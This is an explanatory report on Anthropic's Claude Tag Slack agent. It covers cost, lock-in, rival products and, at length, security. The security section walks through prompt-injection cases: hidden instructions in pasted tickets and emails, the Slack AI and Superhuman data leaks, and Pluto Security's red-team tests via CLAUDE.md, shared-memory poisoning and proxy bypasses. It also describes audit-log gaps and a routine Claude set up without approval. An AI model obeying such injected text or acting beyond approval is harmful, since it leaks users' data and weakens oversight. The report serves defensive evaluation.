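That reply addresses confidential information, but an employee may worry more about their employer. Every member could already read public channels, but Claude makes reading them much easier. A manager who would never go through two years of someone's messages can ask Claude how often that person missed a deadline. Channel boundaries don't prevent this, so a company that wants to stop it needs a policy on what people may ask about their colleagues.

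Another commenter's company wanted its contractors to get answers only about the clients they work for, so it had written its own code to give its agent different access for each person. Claude Tag couldn't do that in channels at launch because access there was shared.

### The price of work in channels

One Hacker News user asked whether the announcement meant that Claude in Slack would now cost the same as developer usage. For work in channels, it essentially would. Theo complained about the same thing, because people get far more usage for their money with individual subscriptions than by paying the full token price.

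Another user wrote "for 8,000 USD / month, no thanks", without saying where the figure came from. It isn't a fixed price. The larger tasks in the earlier cost example cost $10 each, so $8,000 would pay for 800 of them a month, or about 38 every working day. A busy company could reach that, but a single team probably wouldn't.

Nolan suggested that Anthropic included spending limits to calm such concerns. The limits prevent surprise bills but don't make any task cheaper.

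### Who holds a company's working knowledge

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, raised an objection that applies even if Claude Tag works well. AlphaSignal reports him as saying that the more Claude learns about how a company works, the more changing supplier will feel like losing a colleague. Over months, Claude learns who reviews which code, which dashboard people trust and the company's unwritten habits.

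AlphaSignal accepts much of this but points out that customers can inspect and correct the memory. The newsletter's concern is whether another company's agent could use the same material. It advises companies to keep lasting knowledge in documents, code repositories and issue trackers, and to use Claude's memory only for short facts.

This advice is sensible and would deal with most of the problem. Claude's notes are short enough to copy by hand, and the conversations behind them stay in Slack, which the company already depended on. A process that people have adjusted to Claude over time is harder to move. Anthropic's legal-review channel, for example, improves each week as a lawyer approves changes to its instructions. Another agent could read those instructions, but someone would have to test whether it followed them as well as Claude does.

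Theo complained that Claude Tag did not let him switch between companies' models or have one query another for a second opinion, as he likes to do with his own agents. He called this a problem with "the Claude part" and not the Tag part.

### Why commenters wanted Fable back

One Hacker News user wrote, "And here I was thinking we'd be getting Sonnet 5 ..." Eleven days before the launch, Anthropic had withdrawn its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected customers.

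Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a shutdown for everyone. Anthropic turned the models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

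The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding.

Claude Tag ran on Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. The jokes were about Anthropic's priorities, since it had released a Slack agent developers hadn't asked for after they had lost a model they wanted. Claude also went down earlier on launch day, and one commenter asked what would happen to Claude Tag the next time that happened.

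Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable worldwide. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had also agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release. Shihipar told Willison that before their talk he had asked Claude Tag when Fable was coming out, and it had searched Anthropic's Slack for what colleagues had said.

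AlphaSignal cited the suspension as a warning about relying on one supplier. When a model becomes unavailable, a company keeps all of Claude's notes and could continue with an older model. But the order took effect within hours, so a company that gives Claude daily work needs to know how people would do that work without it.

### What customers have said

Anthropic picked the customer comments on its product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, and all of them are favourable. The most informative comes from a company that uses Claude as the first responder to internal bug reports. Claude reads the report, looks at screenshots, checks three connected tools to rule out user error and find the cause, and often drafts a fix. Another customer says Claude handled the follow-ups that people used to forget during a summer of conference planning, so this comment, at least, seems to draw on months of use.

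The other customer comments are less useful for judging results. The payroll company Gusto sees "a lot of potential", and another customer reports that its team had no sceptics. None of the comments includes a cost, an error rate or a comparison with how the work went before. Anthropic published detailed accounts of daily use in August, but they came from its own employees. A customer's record of how many of Claude's bug fixes its engineers accepted, and what those fixes cost, would be more useful than any of these comments.

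## Claude Tag, Slackbot and rival agents in workplace chat

Salesforce owns Slack and sells two AI products there: Slackbot, an assistant for each employee, and Agentforce, a platform companies use to build agents. Salesforce still promoted Claude Tag on social media when Anthropic launched it. The Information, a technology news site, reported that this confused some Salesforce employees, because Slackbot does similar work and runs on Anthropic's technology.

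Semjonova (2026), in *Claude Tag Raises a Bigger Question*, writes that some of these employees saw almost no difference between the two. She also reports that Andrej Karpathy posted and then deleted a comment that Claude Tag was not like "some crappy Slack bot". She describes Karpathy as an Anthropic employee, which is a reason to discount his launch-day praise.

### Slackbot

For years, Slackbot was a simple program that sent reminders and automatic replies. Salesforce rebuilt it as an AI agent and released the new version on 13 January 2026 to customers on two of Slack's higher-tier plans, Business+ and Enterprise+. Salesforce (2026) says it needs no installation or training.

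Slackbot works for one person at a time. It can use the messages, files and channels that person can see, and its replies are private to them. It can look up what a team decided about a budget, draft a project update, find a meeting time and set reminders. It can also use customer records from Salesforce's software, for example to prepare someone for a sales call.

Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said in the spring that Slackbot was built on Claude Opus 4.6, according to CRN's *Salesforce CEO Benioff Calls Slackbot A ‘Transformational’ Channel Moment*. Claude Tag launched on Opus 4.8, a later version of the same model, so the products differ mainly in what surrounds the model.

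Salesforce has kept adding to Slackbot. In March it announced more than 30 new capabilities, including meeting transcription and carrying out tasks in other companies' tools. CRN reported that memory and a "deep research" feature would follow in May. Around 1 September, AlternativeTo's *Slackbot gets Big Mode, Deep Research, and Skill Sets* (2026) still listed deep research as new, so it may have arrived late. The same update added a full-screen workspace and sets of reusable skills that teams can share.

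Eligible Slack plans include Slackbot, while Anthropic charges for Claude Tag's work by the token. For a company already on one of those plans, Slackbot is therefore the cheaper way to get a summary.

The evidence that Slackbot saves time is no better than the evidence that Claude Tag does. One customer quoted in the January announcement estimated that it saved 90 minutes a day or more. In August Salesforce said its own employees were saving 8.1 million hours a year. Across roughly 75,000 people, that is about two hours each a week, which is far less than the customer's estimate but still a lot if the figure is right.

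### Agentforce agents in Slack

Companies can use Agentforce to build agents for particular jobs and put them in Slack. Salesforce's *Humans and agents work side-by-side in Slack* gives examples such as sorting incoming requests, sending a document to the right person for approval and updating a customer's record. These agents can use only the data and channels the company permits, and administrators can audit what they do. An Agentforce agent suits a process the company can define in advance, such as approving discounts, while people can give Claude Tag whatever task comes up in a channel.

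Claude is one of the models Agentforce uses. Salesforce offers it through Amazon's Bedrock service, inside what Salesforce calls its "trust boundary", and says this lets customers in regulated industries use it. Claude Tag runs on Anthropic's own service, which keeps session transcripts, so a bank might accept Claude in Agentforce but refuse Claude Tag.

Salesforce's public help agent described the products as "integrated layers" when users asked how they fit together, and said that Agentforce orchestrated everything, including Claude Tag's answers. Semjonova objects that this doesn't explain when someone would need Claude Tag's "advanced AI", since Slackbot uses AI too. The answer also appears to be wrong, because a company can set up Claude Tag with a Claude plan and a Slack workspace, without Agentforce.

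Slack regards Slackbot as a more traditional assistant with deep links to Slack, and Claude Tag as a teammate people can delegate work to, according to Engadget's *Anthropic partnered with Slack to add Claude as your new teammate* (2026). Engadget added this explanation when it corrected its launch article and changed the headline.

### One request through both products

Suppose Maya, who manages customer support, wants a list of customer issues still open this week. One is a broken export button, which needs a code fix.

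**With Slackbot,** Maya asks in private. Slackbot searches everything in Slack that she can see, including private channels she belongs to, and can add customer records from Salesforce. Only she sees the list, so she has to post it herself if she wants colleagues to check it. Slackbot can pass work to agents made by other companies, so she can have it send the export button fix to a coding agent if her company has one. Otherwise an engineer has to fix it.

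**With Claude Tag,** Maya asks in the support channel. Claude reads that channel, searches the public ones and queries any tools an administrator has connected. It can't look in Maya's other private channels, and it can't see Salesforce records unless the channel has access to them. Claude posts the list in the thread, where Ben, an engineer, notices that two entries describe the same fault. He asks Claude to fix the export button. If the channel has access to the right repository, Claude writes the fix and opens a pull request.

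Slackbot might therefore produce the more complete list, but Claude Tag can also do the repair. At the $2 per task assumed in the earlier cost example, Claude Tag's two jobs would cost $4.

| | Slackbot | Claude Tag in a channel |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Whose access it uses | The person asking | Claude's own accounts, as an administrator has set them up |
| Who sees the work | The person asking | Everyone in the channel |
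| What it remembers | Salesforce scheduled a memory feature for May 2026 | Notes on the channel and the workspace, shared with colleagues |
| Who pays | The company, through its Slack plan | The company, by the token |

Slackbot uses Maya's own permissions, so it can't show her anything she isn't allowed to see. That avoids the main objection to agent identity, although Maya can still paste a confidential detail into a channel by mistake. But because her conversation with Slackbot is private, Ben can't continue or correct it.

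The view of employees who saw little difference between Claude and Slackbot is more convincing for direct messages, where Claude works privately for one person and uses that person's own connectors, much as Slackbot does. A company that wants an assistant only for private questions has little reason to pay for both.

### Why Salesforce lets Anthropic in

Salesforce and Anthropic have been partners since 2024, according to The AI Economy's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026). Salesforce is also an investor in Anthropic, a large customer, a supplier and a competitor.

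The investment is a stake of about 1%, according to TNW's *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*. At the $965 billion valuation reported in June, 1% would be worth about $9.7 billion. The same article reports that Agentforce brings in $800 million a year, up 169% from the year before.

Salesforce's large stake in Anthropic gives it little reason to promote Claude Tag, though. If Claude Tag took a tenth of Agentforce's revenue, or $80 million a year, it would have to earn Anthropic $8 billion a year before Salesforce's 1% share of that revenue matched the loss. The comparison is rough because investors value the two companies' revenue differently, but the gap is wide enough that Salesforce probably has other reasons to promote Claude Tag.

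A more likely explanation is that Salesforce wants Slack to be the place where people use agents, whoever makes them. After the launch, Rob Seaman, who runs Slack, called it "the only layer in the AI stack where teams work together", TechFinitive reported. The statement shows Salesforce's priorities, though Microsoft, which owns Teams, would dispute the word "only". In April, Seaman told The AI Economy (2026) that within two years Slack would have more agents than humans as users. A company can create agents far more easily than it can hire people, so his prediction could come true without agents doing most of the work. Still, it explains why Slack would rather host other companies' agents than turn them away.

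Slack might also lose customers if it refused rival agents. *Anthropic攻入微软腹地*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, argues that companies could move to another platform to get Claude Tag, so letting it in is a defensive step. *Salesforce AI Co-opetition Explained* describes the strategy as keeping options open, since companies will use Claude inside Slack if it becomes the agent they want, and Salesforce will do even better if Agentforce pulls ahead.

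That argument is persuasive as long as customers stay in Slack. It is less persuasive about Salesforce's revenue, because a company that uses Claude Tag instead of Agentforce pays Anthropic for the agent's work and Salesforce only for Slack.

### How far each company depends on the other

Benioff said in May that Salesforce would probably spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mainly for coding. He expected this to make everything "cheaper to make" (Quartz, 2026). He also called for a routing layer to choose between the most powerful models and smaller ones (TNW, *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year*, 2026). Such a layer could reduce the bill and would make it easier to replace Claude for simple tasks.

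Three months later, on 26 August, Salesforce and Anthropic announced an expanded partnership called Claudeforce. Salesforce (2026) named Claude the default model for Slack and Slackbot and promised Claude Code and Claude Enterprise to all its developers and knowledge workers. Anthropic uses Salesforce to manage its customer relationships and Slack for its internal work.

The first product of the partnership is a plugin that lets salespeople work with Salesforce's data inside Claude. It has 37 prebuilt skills, such as preparing for a meeting or checking how a deal is going. When Claude changes a record, the change goes through Salesforce, so the company's business rules still apply.

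This poses a risk to Salesforce similar to the one Claude Tag poses in Slack. If salespeople spend the day in Claude, Salesforce still holds the data and enforces the rules, but Anthropic controls the interface they use. Benioff seems to accept this. In the announcement he said, "Here, the UI is the AI," meaning that the AI replaces fixed menus and forms.

Salesforce keeps more control in Slack. Slack's terms forbid bulk copying of messages, so an outside agent has to fetch what it needs through Slack's interfaces. Claude's notes and transcripts preserve some of what it has read, but Anthropic can't take a customer's whole archive and build a rival to Slack on it. Salesforce could also tighten the terms again, so Anthropic's position in Slack is less secure than the friendly announcements suggest.

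### Slack Code puts several agents side by side

Slack opened further to outside agents on 20 August with Slack Code. When someone mentions a coding agent on a complex project, the agent can open a "code channel" with separate tabs for the conversation, the plan, the code changes and a preview of the result. The channel archives itself when the work is finished but remains searchable.

Steigman and Bowman (2026) explain in *Slack Code* that Slack's engineers found threads too cramped for long coding jobs, while private windows hid the work from colleagues. Claude Tag can open a code channel when a user asks for one, and people can still follow progress from the original thread. Steigman and Bowman say more than 70% of code channels open and close within a day. That suggests most jobs so far have been small, although Slack designed the channels for complex ones.

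Code channels are free on every Slack plan, but customers buy access to each agent separately. TNW's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* (2026) takes this as a sign of which of the two Salesforce expects to be valuable. Salesforce may instead be offering free channels to bring more of a company's work into Slack, which it does charge for.

Accounts differ on whether Slack Code always requires human approval. According to TNW, a Slack spokesperson said it "requires" a person to sign off on actions such as merging code into the live product, but Steigman and Bowman write only that high-stakes changes "can" go to a person for approval. A company that needs a guarantee would still need to restrict merging in GitHub, as it would with Claude Tag in an ordinary thread.

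*Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Slack's executives also argue that working in view of colleagues discourages poor-quality AI code. Colleagues can catch a wrong assumption early, but TNW points out that a thumbs-up in a busy channel isn't a code review, and that a designer who likes the preview may not be able to judge the code behind it.

The interfaces that agents need for Slack Code were still in beta at launch, and Slack had opened them only to selected partners. Slack plans to open them to other developers, but until then it decides which of Claude Tag's competitors can also work with Slack Code.

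### The main rivals

**Devin**, Cognition's coding agent, is the closest rival to Claude Tag for programming. In a demonstration that Nuñez describes, someone reports a broken feature in a channel. Devin acknowledges the message with an emoji, investigates, opens a pull request and tags the person responsible for that code. It tests the fix by opening the product in a browser on its own computer, then posts screenshots and a recording to show that it works. When a designer adds a design file to the channel during the job, Devin incorporates it into the work.

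Jeff Wang, a Cognition executive, told reporters the company was merging ten times as many pull requests as a few months earlier, with about 40% more staff. That works out to roughly seven times as many per person. Like Anthropic's 65%, the figure doesn't measure the size or usefulness of the pull requests. Wang also said a person still approves every merge, but this might end within a year.

**OpenAI's Workspace Agents** came out in April for business customers, two months before Claude Tag. According to Law, they work across Slack, Google Drive, Microsoft's applications, Salesforce and Notion. OpenAI is also a partner in Slack Code, but at launch Steigman and Bowman listed ChatGPT as coming soon, while the agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel were already working.

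**Perplexity's Computer**, the AI search company's agent for businesses, also connects directly to Slack, according to The Executive Brief. Semjonova points out that Salesforce has not promoted the agents from Perplexity, OpenAI or the software company Atlassian the way it has promoted Claude Tag.

**Microsoft's Copilot** is strongest in Teams, because many Teams customers also use Microsoft's email, documents and calendar. Slack, which competes with Teams, argues that Copilot soon reaches its limits when asked to connect a Teams call with related documents and emails, but offers no test to support this. Microsoft has also brought GitHub Copilot, its coding agent, into Teams, according to The Executive Brief.

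Smaller companies are selling similar products. Viktor raised $75 million in May for an AI coworker in Slack and Teams, and in July Jack Dorsey's company Block launched Buzz, a workspace for people and agents together. Slack's marketplace has more than 500 AI apps and agents. An agent in a channel is no longer unusual, so companies choosing between them have more reason to compare access controls, cost and how much of the agents' work their staff accept.

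### Whether Claude Tag has reached Microsoft Teams

Anthropic said at launch that it wanted to offer Claude Tag beyond Slack. TNW reported that Microsoft Teams, email and project-management tools would follow "in the coming weeks".

About a week after the launch, The Information, citing one person briefed on the discussions, reported that Anthropic had told Microsoft it planned to develop a similar feature for Teams. The Information also reported that Microsoft and Salesforce had decided to treat their chat apps as platforms for any agent their customers want.

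The original report described only a plan, but later accounts overstated it. 董 dated the story to 1 July and wrote that Claude Tag was about to be formally integrated into Teams, and the article's summary described the integration as already complete.

Anthropic does not appear to have released a Teams version by early December 2026. On 28 August, two months after the "coming weeks" report, it wrote that Claude Tag brings Claude into "chat tools like Slack" and named no other tool. Its Claude Code documentation calls Claude Tag "a Slack integration".

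A Teams version would let companies use Claude Tag without Salesforce's Slack, and Claude Tag would then compete with Copilot inside Microsoft's own product. For now, a company that uses only Teams would have to adopt Slack to get Claude Tag, a large change to make for one agent when Copilot and Viktor already work in Teams.

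## Security risks and the tests published in July 2026

Claude Tag reads text that outsiders may have written, holds credentials for a company's systems and can send information out. An agent with only one of these abilities can do limited harm if misled. If an agent has all three, an outsider who gets a few sentences in front of it may be able to make it fetch private data and send it away. Willison (2026) labels such cases "lethal trifecta" on his blog.

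An outsider without a Slack account can still try to manipulate Claude through text it may read during ordinary work. Staff paste customers' emails into channels, customers write support tickets, and anyone can open an issue on most public GitHub repositories.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone adds text to the material so that the model will mistake it for an instruction.

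Suppose Maya pastes a customer's complaint into a channel and asks Claude to summarise it. The complaint ends with an instruction for any AI reading it to finish with a pancake recipe. If Claude's summary ends with a recipe, the injection has worked, and Claude has followed an instruction from someone with no account in the company's Slack. The recipe is harmless, but the customer could have asked for other customers' details instead.

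Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks Claude to answer the meeting requests in their inbox. One email contains an instruction to forward confidential emails to an outside address before drafting the replies. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the person can't see it, but Claude can.

Researchers have made such attacks work on real products. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that a message in a public Slack channel could manipulate Slack AI, then Slack's own assistant, into leaking a secret from a private channel that the attacker couldn't read, if the victim clicked a link that Slack AI produced. More recently, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email caused the assistant to copy dozens of other messages, some of them financial or medical, into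 the attacker's Google Form. Both companies fixed the flaws.

### How Anthropic keeps credentials away from Claude

Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection, but Claude Tag's strongest defences don't depend on the model. As Anthropic explained in May 2026, credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter, whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

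The Agent Proxy, the network layer between the sandbox and the outside world, makes this possible. When Maya asks how many support tickets are open, the request goes through these steps:

1. Claude prepares a request to the ticket system. The sandbox doesn't contain the real key. When the engineer who wrote *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* looked for an Amazon key, the value was just the words "proxy-injected".
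2. The request goes to the Agent Proxy, which compares its destination with the rules the administrator has set.
3. If a rule for the ticket system matches, the proxy fetches the key from a separate store, adds it and sends the request.
4. The ticket system sees a request from Claude's service account and returns the answer.

The administrator can also list websites that Claude may visit without a key. The proxy blocks everything else, according to Anthropic. An administrator can further limit a key to one part of a website or to read-only requests. With a read-only rule on the ticket system, Claude can't change a ticket even if a prompt injection leads it to try.

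A third, broader setting covers the whole environment, and Claude can reach a website if any one of the three settings allows it. If the administrator removes a file-sharing site from a channel's list but the environment setting allows every site, Claude can still reach it. Pluto Security therefore advises checking all three settings.

The Agent Proxy can block a website, but it can't determine whether Claude should be sending particular data to a site the company allows. In the Superhuman case, the attacker's form was on a Google site that the product already allowed. If Claude can write to a public GitHub repository, it could publish private data there without trying a blocked address. Anthropic warns developers who use its sandbox software to make sure an agent can't pass data on through an allowed site.

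Claude can also download software packages from the main public registries by default. The engineer pointed out that a malicious package could run code in the sandbox with full control of the machine. The sandbox holds no real keys, but the package could read whatever files Claude was working on.

Web search is another exception, because it runs on Anthropic's servers, where the proxy's rules don't apply. Pluto Security doesn't consider it a way to steal data, since a search returns only short extracts from the results. The search terms do leave the company, but an attacker normally wouldn't see them.

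When Claude reads a channel's history, the tool that fetches the messages puts a notice before them saying that the content is untrusted and that Claude should treat it as data. This probably helps, but the notice is just text, so it works only if Claude follows it.

**GitHub Actions.** Many companies use GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, to test and release their software, so its jobs often hold powerful secrets. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, Claude can't manually start a workflow, approve a waiting one, delete workflow logs or disable a workflow, and no setting changes this. But it can re-run a job, propose edits to a workflow file and push code, which starts any job that the company has set to run on a push. A company that releases software automatically on every push therefore still needs its own approval step. Pluto Security wrote that Anthropic blocks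 all writes to the service and so prevents tampering outright, but the block Anthropic describes is narrower.

In August, after an unrelated attack on coding agents, Willison (2026) endorsed four precautions for anyone whose agents might attract attackers: running agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials out of their reach. Claude Tag's design does well on all of these except monitoring.

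### What happened when Pluto Security tried to mislead Claude

In July 2026, Pluto Security published the most thorough outside tests of Claude Tag. It used a live Slack workspace, websites and code repositories that it controlled. The testers planted harmless facts and instructions that they would recognise if they turned up in the wrong place, then compared the results with Anthropic's documentation and logs.

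Pluto Security sells software for controlling workplace AI, and both of its articles end with an invitation to get in touch. It had a commercial reason to find problems, so its favourable results are more believable.

In the injection tests, a person gave Claude an ordinary request, such as summarising a ticket, and the testers had hidden an instruction in the material:

| Where the instruction was | What Claude did |
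| :- | :- |
| A ticket pasted into Slack | Summarised the ticket, refused the instruction and pointed it out |
| A GitHub issue | The same |
| A repository's documentation | Refused the instruction |
| A bug-report template with fields for private details about the computer | Filed the report without the details and warned about the template |
| The repository's CLAUDE.md file | Followed a harmless formatting rule but refused to post messages or sign as someone else |

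The testers also wrote a channel instruction that told Claude to treat orders in pasted tickets as already approved. Claude followed the harmless part and ignored the rest. In another test, it refused to set up a daily job because the request came from inside a ticket.

The CLAUDE.md result is the most concerning. Claude treats this file as the team's own conventions, so anyone who can get a change into it can influence how Claude works. The testers did not get Claude to do anything harmful this way, but they declined to call the route safe.

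They were just as careful about the results as a whole. They had tried only a small set of attacks, and a model may respond differently to the same text on another day. Even 30 refusals in 30 attempts would be statistically consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%. A much lower rate would also be a problem if an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, then:

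- chance that 100 attempts all fail: 0.99^100 = 37%
- chance that at least one succeeds: 63%

OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, warns in its documentation that attackers who adapt their methods after failed attempts have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time in published tests. It adds that smaller and older models are easier to mislead. Claude Tag administrators can choose a model for each channel, and a cheaper one may therefore be a poor choice where Claude reads customers' messages.

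The July results also cover only one model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. These newer models may well resist injection better, but a company that has switched to one can't conclude that from Pluto Security's tests.

### Whether blocked websites stayed blocked

The testers asked Claude to contact one of their own websites, which no administrator had allowed. The Agent Proxy refused the connection. Pluto Security then found a single matching entry in Anthropic's log, at 11:09 UTC on 8 July, with the name of the website, the reason for the refusal, and the Slack user and thread the request came from.

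Claude's separate tool for reading web pages didn't get around the block either. The request failed before the page loaded, and a unique word the testers had put on the page never appeared in Claude's answer. When they disguised an address, Claude refused to try it. Slack automatically visits links to create previews, so the testers had to filter out those visits before concluding that none had come from Claude.

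*Inside Claude Tag for Slack* reports a different result from about a week after the launch. The engineer asked Claude to contact an outside server, which received the start of an encrypted connection from Anthropic's network. The engineer doesn't mention sending any data over it. The article also says the proxy blocked every site not on its list, and it doesn't explain why this connection got through. It describes log entries for requests that the proxy passed on because it had no rule for the site, although Anthropic says such requests fail.

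The two companies may have had different environment settings, or Anthropic may have changed the proxy before 8 July. Pluto Security's result is better documented because the log confirms it. An administrator can find out which result applies to their own company by asking Claude to open a harmless website that nobody has allowed.

The engineer also tried to get from the sandbox into other customers' sessions or the computer hosting it, and found that the separation held.

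### Private channels, shared memory and unapproved routines

People could not use Claude to read a private channel they weren't in. When they asked in another channel for a summary of the private one, Claude replied that it couldn't find the channel. Claude also ignored messages that programs posted through Slack's interface, so in July an attacker who hijacked a Slack integration could not use it to give Claude instructions directly.

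The memory that public channels shared in July was less secure. Pluto Security had Claude save a made-up fact in one public channel. When a second user, who had never joined that channel, asked about the fact in another, Claude repeated it word for word and linked to the original message. Later, Claude brought up the fact in response to a broad question that didn't mention it. Claude added that other people had recently been asking about it, which revealed a little about what they were working on.

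This creates a risk of false information as well as leaks. If someone tells Claude to remember that refunds no longer need a manager's approval, it may repeat this for months to colleagues who don't know where it came from. Claude also told the testers that a note it was saving would be available "in this channel", although the whole workspace could access it. The narrower sharing in place by December reduced both problems but didn't remove them.

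Claude refused to save a value that the testers described as an access code and warned them that others could see the memory. It saved the same value after they described it as harmless. This kind of refusal should catch an honest mistake, but it won't stop someone who lies about what they are saving.

The testers also asked Claude for a daily status post. Claude set up the routine without asking for confirmation or anyone else's approval, and said that any member of the channel could change or pause it. According to Pluto Security, the routine would keep running after its creator left the company, and would stop only if someone removed the creator from the channel. A daily status post is harmless, but a routine can use every tool the channel has, and it may keep running unnoticed after a former employee's accounts are closed.

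### What the logs record

Anthropic said in its post on agent identity that it recorded every routine, every memory change and every network call made with Claude's credentials. The log customers could download in July contained much less.

The July version of Anthropic's guide *Review what Claude Tag has done* described an Audit page where administrators had three tabs. One listed routines and another linked to Claude's notes. The third tab, which appeared only if Anthropic had enabled it for the organisation, offered an hourly file of the calls Claude had made through the Agent Proxy. The file left out Git traffic, which Claude uses to copy and push code, and MCP traffic, which it uses for many of its connectors.

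Claude does most of its consequential work through those routes. When Pluto Security had Claude open a GitHub issue, the action did not appear in the file for that hour or in the files for the surrounding hours. The routine that the testers created left no entry either, because Claude posts to Slack through MCP.

For each direct request, the log file listed the Slack user who had triggered it and a link to the thread. The engineer's log had 420 entries from three hours of testing by three people, so a larger company would need software to sort through its own.

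**Tracing an action back to a person.** Anthropic and Pluto Security both tell customers to rely on each tool's own log for the rest. Suppose a security officer finds that 200 customer records were changed at 2:10 p.m. The database's log shows what changed and that Claude's service account did it, but not who asked Claude to do it. To find out, she has to look for a Slack thread where Claude was working at that time. A pull request would be easier to trace because Claude includes a link to the thread in it.

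If a routine made the change, she needs to know who set it up. According to Anthropic's guide, a routine's details include its creator, but the record Pluto Security examined didn't show one. Until a company has checked this, it should keep its own list of routines and their owners.

Finding the right thread may not show who was responsible, because several people may have steered it before Claude changed anything. The Cloud Security Alliance pointed out in an August article that giving Claude its own identity shows who acted, but not who authorised the action or who should see the result.

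By December, Anthropic called the network file "best effort" and warned that a missing entry didn't prove that Claude had made no request. This was more honest than its earlier promise. Only Owners could open the page, which Anthropic had renamed Activity.

Enterprise customers did get a much better record. They can read full session transcripts, including each tool call and its result, through Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for auditing software. This access appears to have come after the earlier Slack app closed in August, since Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* mentions the closure and says Claude Tag had no Compliance API coverage. The security officer could search the transcripts for the change and go straight to the conversation that led to it. Team customers still have to reconstruct what happened from Slack and the tools' logs.

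Some gaps in the records remain even on the Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic, Slack's log shows when Claude joins a channel but doesn't name an inviter if Claude joined because a member pressed a button or an automatic rule ran. Deleting a channel in Slack can delete Claude's records of it, and Anthropic says its own audit log doesn't record deletions that start in Slack. A company that may need transcripts as evidence should copy them regularly.

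### A safer configuration

Pluto Security concludes that a company's security depends mostly on how it configures Claude Tag. The default settings don't help much. Dern says setup is confusing until one has learned the steps. In July, the setup window recommended turning Claude on for the whole workspace. Limiting a tool to a single channel took more effort, because the channel didn't appear as an option until someone had configured that channel.

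The following starting points combine Pluto Security's advice with Anthropic's:

| Setting | Starting point | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Who can use Claude | Members of the company's Claude organisation, or chosen roles on Enterprise | By default, anyone in the workspace can |
| Tools for the whole workspace | None, or a few read-only ones | Every channel inherits them |
| Tools that can change data | Small private channels only | Anyone in the channel can use them through Claude |
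| Code | Named repositories, read-only unless the team needs more | "All repos" includes code that has nothing to do with the channel |
| Websites | Exact addresses | One broad rule overrides all the narrow ones |
| Plugins | Only those that someone has read | Their instructions shape what Claude does |
| Unprompted replies | Off in sensitive channels | Claude reads messages there to decide whether to answer |
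| Routines | A regular check against the list of owners | Nobody has to approve them |

The most useful of these precautions is to separate reading from acting. For example, a support team might want Claude to summarise customers' emails and issue refunds. If Claude does both in one channel, a customer could include an instruction to issue a refund in an email, and Claude would have the access to do it. The team can instead give Claude read-only tools in the channel where the emails arrive, and put the refund tool in a private channel with four members who type their requests themselves.

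The channel with the emails should be private too. Claude can search public channels from a private one, so it could otherwise come across the same customer's instruction while handling a refund. The refund tool should also have its own limit on the amount, in case an instruction gets through some other way.

Someone should review changes to CLAUDE.md as carefully as changes to the program's code. Companies should also limit the rules that let Claude skip its permission checker. Administrators can write these rules as ordinary sentences, and a loosely worded one could approve more than its author meant.

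If something goes wrong, removing Claude from a channel stops it from responding there, but according to Anthropic the channel's memory and routines remain stored and come back if someone adds Claude again. The credentials also stay in their access bundle. The surest way to cut off access is to cancel Claude's key in the tool itself, because the key then stops working whatever Claude's settings are. The company using Claude can review the routines and notes afterwards.

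### Incidents and new controls since August

Nobody appears to have publicly reported an attack on a company through Claude Tag by early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring because companies don't always disclose attacks, and a company that relied on the July log could have missed an attack that went through GitHub or a connector.

Anthropic has added several controls, mostly for Enterprise customers. Since 6 August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan third-party skills and plugins for malicious content when someone uploads or edits them. This is useful for Claude Tag, whose marketplace had 84 plugins in July. Anthropic still describes the scanner as a beta.

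A more important addition lets companies check Claude's work with their own software. Anthropic announced it on 5 August in *Inference hooks* (2026), and by November it covered Claude Tag. According to the *Inference hooks* documentation, Anthropic sends the conversation to the company's server before the model receives a new request, and waits up to five seconds by default for the server to allow or deny the request. If the company turns on a further setting, the server also checks Claude's tool calls before any of them runs.

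This partly addresses Pluto Security's main reservation, that customers can't control how well Claude resists injection. If a company allows GitHub, the Agent Proxy wouldn't stop a hidden instruction that makes Claude copy customer records into a public GitHub issue. A server that recognises customer records could block the action even if the injection has worked.

The server has to recognise the problem from text alone, since Anthropic doesn't send it images. It can't remove a sensitive line and let the rest through. The company also has to decide whether Claude stops working or requests go through unchecked when its server is down. At first, the company can run the checks without blocking anything and see how often they would have blocked a request.

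Each check covers the whole Slack conversation, so if a user pastes a card number into a thread and the server denies the request, it may also deny every later request in that thread. The user has to edit the card number out of the message before restarting the session, because the new session rereads whatever is still in Slack.

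## Acting without being tagged: routines and the August 2026 change

Claude can start work in a channel without a new request in two ways. It can run a routine, a standing job that someone has scheduled or tied to an event. It can also decide for itself that a message deserves a response, which Anthropic at first called "ambient" behaviour. Claude then chooses both the task and the timing, so the team depends on its judgement of when to speak. On 13 August 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude makes that judgement.

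### Routines

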